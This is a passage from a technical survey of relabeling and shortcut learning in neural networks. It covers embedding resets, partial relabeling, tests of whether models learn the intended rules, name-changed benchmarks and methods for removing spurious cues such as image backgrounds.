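These results are consistent with the weaker ones on reversed labels. The picture demonstrations match the question and the usual meaning of every word, so the model only has to count the visible legs instead of relying on what it learned about peacocks. Reversed labels contradict both the instruction and the usual meaning of the words. The picture experiments also used larger models and more demonstrations, which could explain part of the difference.

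However, demonstrations can't easily teach a model an ability it lacks. They didn't reliably improve counting of 8 to 16 simple shapes, where expectations about animals don't interfere. A model that fails on renamed or misleading inputs may therefore be relying too much on names, or it may lack the skill the task requires. More relabeling directly addresses only the reliance on names.

### Resetting embeddings during training

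Models can lose the ability to handle new names during ordinary training. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2025) defines structural in-context learning as in-context learning that still works when random vectors replace the embeddings of one or more tokens. In a sentence like "the gluck is wug", a reader can tell from the structure alone that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" an adjective.

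They tested saved versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, with random vectors in place of the noun and the adjective. Early in training, the model's internal state distinguished the two well, but by the end it did no better than chance. Accuracy on logic problems with an unseen token also rose and then fell during the training of Pythia, a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

One remedy is active forgetting, which other researchers had used to prepare models for new languages. It replaces all embeddings with new random vectors every k training steps and leaves the other weights unchanged. Each reset erases the associations stored in the embeddings, but a procedure that works from context remains useful. The network also trains on random vectors repeatedly, so a new token is no longer unusual.

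Anand and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sentences with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Resetting the embeddings every 1,000 steps led to nearly perfect accuracy on unseen words, but the models no longer memorized anything about familiar words. The researchers therefore developed temporary forgetting:

1. Reset all embeddings every k steps.
2. Stop the resets after N steps, where N is much larger than k.
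3. Continue with ordinary training, so that the embeddings can store information about common words.

| When the vectors change | Unseen words | Stored facts about common words |
|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | Ability appears early, then disappears | Kept |
| Every k steps throughout training | Nearly perfect | Lost |
| Every k steps, only during the first N | Nearly perfect with well-chosen k and N | Kept |
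| Every sequence (lexinvariant model) | Same as any other word | None |

Increasing N makes the model rely more on context, and decreasing it makes the model rely more on memory. If N is too small, the model may eventually lose its ability to handle unseen words. Penalizing large weights more strongly can preserve in-context learning for familiar words, but it did not preserve it for unseen ones.

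After ordinary training, the embeddings of nouns and adjectives formed separate clusters far from the random starting vectors. After temporary forgetting, only common words formed such clusters. Rare words stayed closer to their starting values, which probably explains why the network could treat unseen words the same way as rare ones.

Resets during training can't help a model that has already been trained, so Anand and colleagues also tried a version for further training. For 2,000 steps on Wikipedia text, they replaced the embeddings of about 10 percent of the tokens in GPT-2 large with random vectors, updated the model, and restored the original embeddings at each step. They tested whether the model preferred Z to Y when completing syllogisms of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are".

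| Syllogisms | Before | After training with random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar letters for X, Y and Z | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Unseen token for X | 2.0% | 92.7% |

The same amount of ordinary training left accuracy on unseen tokens far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The improvement is large, especially since the training text did not consist of syllogisms. But only X was new, so the model never had to produce an unseen symbol. The test with familiar letters does not show whether the model kept its factual knowledge, and the researchers did not try resets while training a large language model from scratch.

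### Mixing relabeled and natural data

A simpler way to keep both abilities is to relabel only part of the data. In the earlier example, the name fits the program 90 percent of the time. If a share q of the programs receives random names and nothing in a program indicates which ones, the name fits with probability

0.9(1 − q) + 0.5q

A model that matches these probabilities puts less weight on the name as q grows:

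| Share relabeled | Odds in favor of what the name suggests | Extra uncertainty on natural programs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 to 1 | 0 bits |
| 20% | 4.6 to 1 | 0.04 bits |
| 50% | 2.3 to 1 | 0.17 bits |
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 0.53 bits |

With 20 percent relabeled, the model loses only about 7 percent of the information in the name. Independent evidence from the structure can now outweigh a misleading name at odds of 5 to 1, whereas before the odds had to exceed 9 to 1. If the structure gives no evidence either way, the model still follows the name.

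Marking relabeled examples would let the model use names normally everywhere else. But the model might then ignore misleading names only when the marker is present, which wouldn't help with names that nobody can mark in advance.

Huang and colleagues tested partial relabeling by remapping tokens with a probability of 20 percent. They replaced the selected tokens with other real tokens rather than random vectors, because learned embeddings often become longer than random ones, and a model could recognize the random ones and ignore them. On a collection of varied language tasks with three demonstrations each, the resulting model was 25 percent more likely to outperform an ordinary model than to underperform it. Tasks that involved retrieving information from the prompt benefited most. The experiment was a small illustration and doesn't establish that 20 percent is the best share.

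Partial relabeling can also merge two names by accident. If "count" becomes "total" while an existing "total" keeps its name, the program has two variables with the same name. To avoid this, one can permute the selected names only among themselves, or use replacement names that don't occur in the example.

### Deciding how much to relabel

A useful check is whether a person could still work out the answer from the relabeled example alone. If not, relabeling has removed information that the task needs.

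| Relabeling | When it is suitable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The rules make the names interchangeable, or every example defines them | Sudoku digits, invented symbols in a logic puzzle |
| Partial | Names are usually informative but sometimes new or misleading | Variable names in code, category labels with demonstrations |
| None | The answer depends on a fixed meaning that the example does not supply | Factual questions, digits in ordinary arithmetic |

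A single example can contain both names to randomize and names to keep. In a program, one can rename local variables consistently, but the name of an outside function such as "sort" may be the only indication of what it does.

For partial relabeling, 10 to 20 percent is a reasonable starting point. The experiments with GPT-2 and with partial lexinvariance used shares of tokens in this range, and the symbol-tuning mixture described earlier used a share of training data in the same range. Because these percentages measure different things, they are only a rough guide. One can then raise the share while accuracy on new or misleading names improves, and stop when the drop in accuracy on natural names outweighs the gain. That balance depends on how often each kind of name will occur in use. If misleading names are rare but mistakes on them are serious, a larger drop on natural names may be acceptable.

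## Testing whether a model has learned the structure

A model can score well after relabeled training without having found the intended rule. Researchers use five main kinds of test to tell the difference, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Test | What a pass rules out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out symbols | A table of memorized answers for particular symbols | Wrong rules that ignore names |
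| Agreement across an orbit | Answers that change with the names | Answers that are wrong in the same way under every relabeling |
| Problems that only the intended rule solves | The alternative rules that the researchers thought of | Alternatives that nobody thought of |
| Changed structures, such as other grid sizes or other laws | Rules that fit only the structures in the training data | The cause of a failure, which may have nothing to do with the rule |
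| Interventions on the model's internals | Explanations in which the altered part plays no role | Other parts that do the same job, and behavior on other inputs |

Failing a test doesn't always mean the model has the wrong rule. A network can fail on held-out symbols because their embeddings have collapsed, and the failures on 4×4 Sudoku described earlier may come from how the networks represent positions. A model that passes may also have learned less than it appears to, since even the theory of template tasks guarantees accuracy only on new symbols in familiar patterns.

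### Consistent answers that are wrong

The earlier example with three-letter strings shows how far apart consistency and correctness can be. After training only on the patterns AAB and ABB, the model checks whether the last two symbols differ instead of whether the first two are equal. An alphabet of ten symbols gives 1,000 strings:

| Pattern | Number of strings | Right answer | Model's answer |
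|---|---|---|---|
| AAB | 90 | yes | yes |
| ABB | 90 | no | no |
| AAA | 10 | yes | no |
| ABA | 90 | no | yes |
| ABC | 720 | no | yes |

The model gives the same answer however a string is relabeled, so its agreement is 100 percent in every orbit. It also gets every AAB and ABB string right, including those with held-out symbols. But its accuracy on all 1,000 strings is 18 percent. A model that always answers "no" is just as consistent and gets 90 percent right without comparing any symbols. Reporting accuracy separately for each pattern would show that both models fail on some patterns.

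Average accuracy can also hide inconsistency, as it could for HRM on relabeled Sudokus. Suppose a model answers ten versions of each of ten puzzles and gets 90 percent right. It may have solved every version of nine puzzles and none of the tenth, or failed on one version of every puzzle. A strict score, which counts a puzzle only if the model gets every version right, is 90 percent in the first case and 0 in the second.

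*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) used such a score to test how well language models predict the output of short Python programs. The test gave each of 684 programs ten new inputs. GPT-5.2 got 79.6 percent of the outputs right, but it got all ten right for only 56.1 percent of the programs. If its errors had been spread at random, that second figure would have been about 10 percent, so the errors must be concentrated in certain programs. Gemini 3 Pro got 99.4 percent of the outputs right, and all ten right for 97.2 percent of the programs.

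### Benchmarks with new names

Spiess and colleagues also replaced the names in the original programs with common but irrelevant names from other Python projects. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, replaced names with random strings in 360 planning problems, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *ALIAS*, did the same in 111 tasks that require writing a specification in TLA+, a language for describing how a computer system may behave.

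| Task | Model | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting program output | GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | about 76% |
| Predicting program output | Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Planning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.1% | 64.2% |
| Planning | GPT-5 | 56.9% | 42.2% |
| Planning | DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 25.8% |
| Specifications, graded by name | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.3% | 18.2% |
| Specifications, graded by name | GPT-5 | 9.2% | 7.0% |
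| Specifications, graded by behavior | Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.4% | 35.3% |
| Specifications, graded by behavior | GPT-5 | 10.9% | 10.9% |

The changed names probably explain little of GPT-5.2's large drop in score on program output. Its score fell just as much when the researchers changed the syntax, such as by turning "for" loops into "while" loops, and almost as much when they changed only the inputs. The model may have memorized answers to the original benchmark. The researchers also used each company's default settings, which may allow different amounts of reasoning.

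The specification tasks have a grading problem because 78 of the 111 require the model to use at least one name that the task description never mentions. In one task, the grading program looks for a property called TypeOK, which a model can guess because the name is a common convention in TLA+. After renaming, the program looks for "Octvcq" instead, which no model could guess. Claude Opus 4.8's score on those 78 tasks fell from 11.3 percent to zero.

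Bisharat and colleagues therefore also compared each specification's behavior with that of a correct one, ignoring differences in names, for the 90 tasks where this was possible. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.8 lost only 3.1 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.9 to 7.3.

If renaming still lowers a model's score under fair grading, the cause could be memorization or the difficulty of working with unfamiliar names. To separate the two, the researchers trained two copies of an open model on different halves of the tasks. On tasks that a copy had not trained on, renaming still lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's score by 4.9 points. Gemma 4's score dropped by 1.3 points, too little to distinguish from zero. A lower score after renaming therefore doesn't prove that the model memorized the tasks or that it lacks the intended rule.

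Random names don't always hide what a problem is about. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognized four of the eight kinds of planning problem from their structure alone, including the box-pushing game Sokoban. But this recognition doesn't explain why random names lowered its overall score only slightly, because it solved 7 fewer problems of the kinds it recognized and 7 fewer of the kinds it didn't. It also wrote much more reasoning when the names were random, so accuracy alone understates how much the original names had helped.

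Names can also affect accuracy outside formal tasks. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) reports a test with 508 questions about dialogues between characters. Renaming the characters lowered the accuracy of four models by 3.5 to 9.7 points, although the researchers had removed questions that depended on the names. The models answered without extended reasoning, and the loss might have been smaller with it.

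New names can also be misleading. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found that misleading names in code led models to make more high-confidence errors. To separate this effect from that of novelty, one can compare two renamed versions of each program, as in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026). One version has names similar to the originals, and the other has names from an unrelated program.

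### Control tasks with matched statistics

Renaming can't expose a statistical shortcut that doesn't depend on names. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) presents a test for such shortcuts. The test uses a game with a 7×7 grid of covered tiles, some red and some blue. The player uncovers tiles one at a time and tries to find all the red ones while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. In each version of the game, the red tiles follow one of eight rules, such as forming a rectangle or a symmetric pattern.

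For each rule, the researchers also made control boards with similar statistics:

1. Train a network to predict the color of one hidden tile from the other 48.
2. Start with a board of random colors.
3. Hide each tile in turn and redraw its color at random, using the network's predicted probabilities.
4. Repeat this for 20 passes over the board.

The control boards resemble the originals in the number of red tiles and in how often neighboring tiles match, but they need not follow the rule. A player who uses the rule should therefore do better on the original boards, while one who relies on local statistics should do about equally well on both.

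The 800 human participants did better on the original boards. Four types of neural network, trained separately on each kind of board, did better on the control boards on average. However, the main network did better on the original boards for rectangles and crosses, and people did about equally well on both kinds for symmetry.

These results are good evidence that a network can do well on tasks generated by a rule without using the rule, but weaker evidence of a general difference between people and networks. A neural network generated the control boards, so their patterns may be unusually easy for other networks to learn. People also had a lifetime of experience with rectangles and symmetric shapes, while the networks had no prior training. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on large and varied data might change the outcome, so researchers should repeat the test with current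 language models.

### Separating strategies in In-Context Algebra

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, combined the three strongest kinds of test in one small setting. They trained a 4-layer transformer on facts from the multiplication tables of groups. A fact such as qr = p means that combining q with r gives p. Some of the groups work like addition on a clock, and others consist of the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon.

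Each training sequence contains 200 facts from one or more groups, written with 16 letters. The letters get new meanings in every sequence, so the network has to complete each fact using the earlier ones.

Most of these queries don't require any algebra. A group with 8 members has only 64 different facts. If all 200 facts in a sequence come from this group at random, the last one has already appeared with probability

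1 − (63/64)¹⁹⁹

or about 96 percent. In the actual data, which often mix several groups, copying an earlier fact solves about 90 percent of the queries after 200 facts and 45 percent after 50. High accuracy in training is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything about groups.

Todd and colleagues created five test sets, each designed for one strategy. In the examples below, p, q and r stand for 0, 1 and 2 on a three-hour clock, where 1 + 2 = 0. All test sets except the first leave out exact copies of the query, and the last three also leave out copies with the two letters swapped.

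| Strategy | Earlier facts | Query and answer | Accuracy with 50 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | qr = p | qr = p | 100% |
| Copying with the letters swapped | rq = p | qr = p | 98% |
| Recognizing the identity, the member that changes nothing | pr = r | pq = q | 99% |
| Cancellation, or ruling out answers already used with the same letter | qp = q, qq = r | qr = p, the only letter left | 97% |
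| Associativity, or regrouping a product | qq = r, qr = p, qp = q | rr = (qq)r = q(qr) = qp = q | 60% |

The network did well on the first four and poorly on associativity. Its accuracy on associativity fell from 65 percent with 5 facts to 40 percent with 200, though more facts should never make a problem harder for someone who knows the rules. Accuracy on cancellation also fell, from 97 percent with 50 facts to 76 percent with 200. Long training sequences nearly always contain the answer, so the network had little practice at working it out. Networks of other sizes that did well overall scored from 52 to 88 percent on associativity.

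The researchers also wrote simple programs for the five strategies to see how many queries each could solve. When no copying was possible, recognizing the identity solved 28.7 percent on average, cancellation another 39.1 percent and associativity another 16.9 percent. The network solved 87.3 percent, so it must solve many queries that the identity and cancellation programs cannot, whether by associativity, lucky guesses or some method the researchers did not consider.

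### Finding the head that copies

Good scores on a test set don't prove that the network uses the strategy for which the researchers designed it. To check this, Todd and colleagues used activation patching, which copies part of a network's internal activity from one run into another. For example:

1. Run the network on a sequence that contains "kc = f" and ends with the query "kc =". The right answer is f.
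2. Run it on a second sequence, in which no earlier fact answers the query, and record the probability of f.
3. Run the second sequence again, but replace the output of one attention head at the final equals sign with its output from the first sequence.
4. Subtract the probability of f in step 2 from the probability of f in step 3.

If the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.96, the effect is 0.91. One head in the last layer had an average effect of 0.91, while no other head had an effect above 0.08. The same head also had the largest effect on copying with the letters swapped, at 0.48.

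This head copies whether or not the swap is valid. On a clock, qr and rq are always equal, but a rotation followed by a reflection may differ from the same reflection followed by the same rotation. Among the six symmetries of a triangle, only 40 percent of the pairs of different members give the same result in both orders. On swapped facts from such groups, the letter the head promoted most matched the one it attended to in 97 percent of cases, but was correct in only 32.5 percent. When the researchers inserted a false copy of the query's fact, the head promoted the false answer too. Other heads can correct these mistakes before the network gives its final answer.

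To apply the identity rule, one head promotes both letters in the query and the copying head suppresses the identity, leaving the other letter as the answer. The researchers triggered this rule on queries where it didn't apply by shifting the network's internal state in the direction associated with identity queries and inserting a false fact that made the left-hand letter look like the identity. The network then answered with the right-hand letter 96.1 percent of the time. This is stronger evidence than test accuracy because it shows that changing the proposed mechanism changes the answer as predicted.

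### New groups, weaker laws and abstraction

Todd and colleagues also tested the network on structures that never occurred in training:

| Structure | Laws it must obey | Result when copying is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| New groups with 8 members | All group laws | Nearly perfect |
| Semigroup | Associativity | Good |
| Quasigroup | Cancellation | At most 50% |
| Magma | None | Near zero |

Low accuracy on magmas is expected. A magma is any set with an operation, and if the operation obeys no further law, a missing product can't be inferred from the known ones. But guessing among 16 letters would be right about 6 percent of the time, so the network's near-zero score suggests that it keeps applying group laws where they don't hold. For example, cancellation rules out every answer that has already appeared with the same letter, but in a magma one of those may be right.

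Although the network scored low on quasigroups, its accuracy reached nearly 100 percent when the earlier facts left only one possible answer by cancellation, so the cancellation rule does transfer to a different structure. The good result on semigroups is harder to explain, because associativity is the only law semigroups must obey, and it is the network's weakest skill. The semigroup in the test may have had other regularities that the network could use.

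Whether this counts as abstraction depends on what the network should have abstracted. Todd and colleagues call the network's mechanisms symbolic because these mechanisms use relations between letters that the network infers from the context. They compare the network to a student who manipulates x and y without thinking about their values. The identity and cancellation rules support this description, since they work for any letters and in groups the network has never encountered.

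But a multiplication table with an identity and cancellation is a group only if it is also associative, and the network handles associativity unreliably. It also copies the answer for a·b when asked for b·a, without checking that the order doesn't matter. The network has learned several general rules that don't depend on names. This is a real form of abstraction, but it is not the full concept of a group, and a single accuracy score would not have shown the difference.

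### How language models handle label words

Language models may similarly separate a task from its label words. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) proposed in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* that a model first infers the answer and then translates it into the label words from the prompt. They tested this with tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. One prompt used the labels "true" and "false", and another used "cat" and "dog".

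Suppose the model is about to answer "true" to the first prompt and "dog" to the second, which contains a different question. The researchers copied the internal state at the last position of the first prompt into the same layer of the second. If this state represents the answer independently of the label words, the model should now answer "cat", the second prompt's word for "true". For the 28-layer model Gemma-7B, the result depended on the layer:

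| Layers | Usual answer after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–17 | dog | The model has not yet inferred the answer |
| 18–20 | cat | The answer is there, but not yet as a label word |
| 21–27 | increasingly true | The model has already chosen the label word |

In the middle layers, the swap produced the predicted word at least 70 percent of the time for nearly every set of labels. The pattern also appeared in three other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, and in sentiment and topic classification.

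The copied state might describe only the question, leaving the second run to work out the answer itself. To test this, Tao and colleagues gave the two runs different tasks, so that only the first run had the information needed for the predicted answer. The swap still worked in the middle layers, though less consistently. The experiments mostly covered cases where the model was already more than 70 percent accurate, so they don't explain why unfamiliar labels sometimes make models fail.

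Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced the translation into label words in more detail. In the models they studied, the position of each label in the prompt stores both the label and the class of the sentence before it. When the model reaches the query, a group of attention heads finds the labels stored with the matching class and copies them. This work is spread over dozens of heads, and no single one is essential.

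They compared arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" with natural ones such as "animal" and "food", and then exchanged the natural ones, as in the flipped-label test. For each prompt they measured the margin, which is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the correct label is than the other one. A margin of 0 means that the model has no preference. From the two margins for natural and exchanged labels, they calculated how strongly the model follows the demonstrations (R) and how strongly it follows the usual meaning of the words (P):

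R = (natural + exchanged)/2

P = (natural − exchanged)/2

| Qwen3 model | Arbitrary labels | Natural labels | Exchanged labels | R | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.32 | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.87 | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 1.62 | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 2.43 | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

P directly measures how far a model is from being invariant to an exchange of labels, since an invariant model would have P = 0. In the smallest model, R and P almost cancel when the labels are exchanged. Larger models follow the demonstrations better, but only because R grows faster than P. The influence of word meaning also increases with size, at least up to 8 billion parameters.

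The mechanism depends partly on the labels. Gao and Gao identified 79 heads in the 4-billion-parameter model using arbitrary labels. When they kept only those heads active at the query and gave the model natural labels, R fell by about three quarters. They had to add 110 heads to restore it, many more than they had predicted. The extra heads are mainly involved in choosing the label word, so this is consistent with the earlier finding that models infer the answer before choosing a label word.

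The study covers only short sentences with two classes and at most 12 demonstrations. Within those limits, ordinary instruction tuning did not bring the model closer to invariance. In the instruction-tuned version of the 4-billion-parameter model, R rose to 7.30 and P to 6.75, so the influence of word meaning relative to the demonstrations stayed about the same.

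## Shortcuts that relabeling leaves in place

As in the earlier example of two matching Sudoku cells, relabeling removes a shortcut only if it changes the cue that the shortcut uses. Position and length are the same in every relabeled copy. Copying in the algebra task and relying on puzzle identifiers in ARC both survived relabeling for this reason.

Suppose each string has five digits, one of which occurs twice, and the task is to name the repeated digit. In 90 percent of the training strings, the last digit is one of the two copies.

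| | String | Relabeled string | Right answers | Last digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual case | 47197 | 25805 | 7 and 5 | 7 and 5 |
| Exception | 74719 | 52580 | 7 and 5 | 9 and 0 |

The rule "name the last digit" is right 90 percent of the time, with or without relabeling. In general, if a shortcut s satisfies s(gx) = g s(x), it is right about gx exactly when it is right about x, so relabeling doesn't change its accuracy. If the two copies are in random places at test time, the rule's accuracy falls to 40 percent, because only 4 of the 10 possible pairs of places include the last one.

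Reordering the digits doesn't change which one is repeated, so adding random reorderings to the training data would remove this cue. But permuting digits or positions never changes a string's length, so a model can still use length as a shortcut. Suppose the question is whether the first digit occurs again, and half of the strings have 4 random digits and half have 20. The answer is "yes" for 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 percent of the short strings and 1 − 0.9¹⁹ = 86.5 percent of the long ones. Answering "yes" to every long string and "no" to every short one is right (72.9 + 86.5)/2 = 79.7 percent of the time. Collecting equally many "yes" and "no" strings of each length lowers this shortcut's accuracy to 50 percent.

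*Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) added to the training pictures dots whose color indicated the class, which lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 75 to 28.5 percent. Recoloring the dots removes this shortcut, but it doesn't help if their location indicates the class.

Prompts for language models can contain such cues too. In *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) list several, including word overlap between two passages, the position of the relevant text, and writing style. If all the formal reviews in a prompt are labeled "positive", replacing that label with "foo" leaves formality just as predictive of the label. The paper also reports that larger models are often more prone to shortcuts, possibly because they learn more from the demonstrations.

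### A misleading background in the context

Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to classify pictures from labeled examples in its input (*In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*). They used Waterbirds, a dataset whose training pictures show most waterbirds in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. In the test pictures, the background is unrelated to the type of bird. A pretrained network first converted each picture into an embedding of 768 numbers. Each training sequence contained 512 labeled pictures, and 10 percent of each class had the unusual background.

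At first, the model did not use these examples. Its accuracy on the hardest of the four combinations of bird and background (worst-group accuracy) was about the same with 512 examples as with 2. Every sequence had the same task, so the model relied on in-weights learning.

The researchers then drew a random permutation of the 768 embedding positions for each sequence and applied it to every picture in it. This works like relabeling, but shuffles features instead of names. The model now had to use the examples, but its accuracy was still about 5 points higher on the usual combinations than on the worst group. The permutation moves information about the background and the bird together, so the two remain correlated in every sequence.

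To break the correlation, Harutyunyan and colleagues changed the queries. The labeled examples still mostly had the usual backgrounds, but all four combinations of class and background were equally common among the queries, so relying on the background no longer helped. They inserted a query after every labeled example and hid it from the rest of the sequence, so one sequence could train the model on every context length from 1 to 512. This method requires knowing the background of each training picture.

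On ordinary Waterbirds, balanced queries did no better than permutation alone, because the pretrained embeddings already emphasize birds over backgrounds and left little to fix. The researchers therefore made a harder version, Waterbirds-severe, by adding one fixed vector to the embeddings of pictures with one background and subtracting it from the others. The vector was as long as an average embedding, which made the background trivial to detect. On this version, balanced queries helped a great deal, but only when combined with permutation. Without permutation, the model memorized the task and relied on the background, whichever kind of query was used.

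Harutyunyan and colleagues also gave the model trained on ordinary Waterbirds several other tasks:

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Waterbirds with the two labels swapped | About 2 points lower overall and 5 points lower in the worst group |
| Pairs of bird species, no misleading feature | 99.7% |
| Pairs of amphibian or mammal species, no misleading feature | 98.5% |
| Waterbirds-severe | 100% on usual combinations, 0% on unusual ones |
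| Naming the background instead of the bird | 54.4% overall, 9.3% in the worst group |

The model handled swapped labels well, although the labels' meanings had never changed in training. But it had learned to discard this particular background, not to detect misleading features in general. Even when bird and background were uncorrelated, it identified the background correctly only 58.5 percent of the time.

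Training on many tasks reduced the model's reliance on shortcuts. The researchers took pairs of classes from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal pictures, and created a new misleading feature for each sequence by copying part of the embeddings from one class to a minority of the other. The resulting model almost completely avoided the misleading features in new pairs of classes. On ordinary Waterbirds, it did about as well as the model trained on Waterbirds itself. It still failed completely on Waterbirds-severe, and it worked only when the added vector was shorter than about 40 percent of the length of an average embedding.

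### Randomizing texture

When researchers know which cue they want to remove, they can randomize it directly. The best-known example is *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* by Geirhos et al. (2018). They gave ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, and its top answer was "Indian elephant". They then trained the same architecture on photographs whose textures had been replaced with the styles of random paintings. Because texture no longer predicted the class, the network learned to rely on shape.

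Later work by Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, casts doubt on the original diagnosis. The mixed pictures spread the texture over the background and preserved parts of the second object's shape, and both could have made texture seem more important to the network than it was. The researchers instead suppressed one cue at a time. ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28 percent when they cut the picture into a 6×6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. With shuffled pictures, people kept 76 percent of their accuracy, and a ResNet-50 with a more modern training procedure kept 62 percent.

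These results are consistent with the finding that randomizing texture increases reliance on shape. But Burgert and colleagues cite evidence that randomizing texture can make networks more robust for reasons other than increased reliance on shape, and that a preference for shape doesn't reliably predict how well a network generalizes.

### How removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Randomizing texture can also increase reliance on other cues. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that many pictures of cartons in ImageNet, the collection used to train these classifiers, have a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to the test pictures raised an ordinary network's accuracy on cartons by 30 points. A network trained with random textures relied less on texture, but the watermark raised its accuracy by 36 points.

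To study the effect under controlled conditions, Li and colleagues made UrbanCars, a collection of pictures of cars. The task is to distinguish urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and an object beside the car each match the type of car in 95 percent of the training pictures. One of the methods they tested discards pictures until the labeled groups are equally common. Subtracting the reported gaps from each method's accuracy on ordinary pictures gives the following results:

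| Training | Ordinary pictures | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Balanced by background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Balanced by object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Balanced by both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

Balancing by object nearly eliminated errors caused by unusual objects, but it lowered accuracy on unusual backgrounds from 82.3 to 32.9 percent. Balancing by both object and background prevented this drop but greatly lowered overall accuracy, probably because the rarest group makes up only 0.25 percent of the training pictures, so little data remained.

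Methods that try to infer the shortcut from an early version of the network had similar trouble. An ordinary network's answers matched the background 82.6 percent of the time after one pass over the data and 71.2 percent after two, while its reliance on the object grew. A method that used the network after one pass corrected mainly for the background, and one that used it after two passes corrected mainly for the object.

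Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, alters each known cue separately and trains a different final layer on each kind of altered picture. Another layer estimates which kind of alteration a test picture resembles and weights the final layers' answers accordingly. This avoided the problem on UrbanCars, but someone must identify the cues first.

### Partial coverage and faulty edits

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, uses a linear classifier to explain why the remaining shortcuts can do more harm. Each input contains a core feature, such as the type of car, and several shortcuts. If a feature agrees with the label with probability p, its strength is

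s = ln(p/(1 − p))

An edit covers a shortcut if it replaces that cue at random in every training example, which reduces the weight of the shortcut to zero. When the core feature is intact, the classifier is right if the following margin is positive:

margin = core strength + strength of uncovered shortcuts that agree with the label − strength of uncovered shortcuts that disagree

Suppose the core has strength 2, the background 3 and the object 2.5, which correspond to agreement in about 88, 95 and 92 percent of examples. The margins are then:

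| Misleading cues | Nothing covered | Background covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Background | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Object | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Both | −3.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

Before any correction, a helpful background outweighs a misleading object, so covering the background makes the classifier start to get such pictures wrong. Covering a helpful shortcut of strength s turns a correct answer into a wrong one exactly when the margin was positive but no larger than s. The smallest margin in each column never falls as coverage increases, so worst-group accuracy never falls either. The UrbanCars results fit this pattern. The lowest accuracy was 28.4 percent before correction, 56.2 percent after balancing by background, and 30.7 percent after balancing by object.

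Every group is right once the core is stronger than all uncovered shortcuts combined. It can therefore be enough to cover the strongest ones.

Real edits can also be faulty. For example, a program that replaces the background might damage the bird while the label stays the same. If one shortcut that agrees with the label with probability ρ remains uncovered, all groups stay right as long as the share of edits that reverse the core feature is below

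(p − ρ)/(2p − 1)

where p now refers to the core. With p = 0.95 and ρ = 0.8, the limit is 16.7 percent. It falls to 5.6 percent with ρ = 0.9 and rises to 50 percent when no shortcut remains. The result can be much worse if the training data are otherwise noiseless and the network trains until it fits every example. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, a single faulty edit lowered worst-group accuracy to zero.

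Alavi tested these predictions on bird pictures with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Covering only the background lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3 to 93.5 percent, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5 to 93.4 percent. Covering both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2 percent. When only the background was covered, making 5 percent of the edits faulty lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4 to 63.4 percent.

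Another experiment used pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial shortcuts. Training against four of them made the other four more harmful, lowering accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only those four were misleading.

Alavi's method, PEEL, covers shortcuts one after another:

1. Propose edits that might change a shortcut, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. Measure how much each edit changes the model's margin, and compare this with irrelevant edits such as slight crops.
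3. Inspect a random sample of the edits that remain, and discard any type that often damages the object.
4. Retrain the model on edited pictures, with a penalty for inconsistent outputs.
5. Repeat until no edit changes the margin more than the irrelevant ones do.

A second version proposes its own edits by comparing pictures the model gets wrong or is unsure about with pictures it classifies confidently. It then either chooses from a library of exact edits or has an image generator make them. The table compares its worst-group accuracy with that of the best method that uses labels for the misleading feature:

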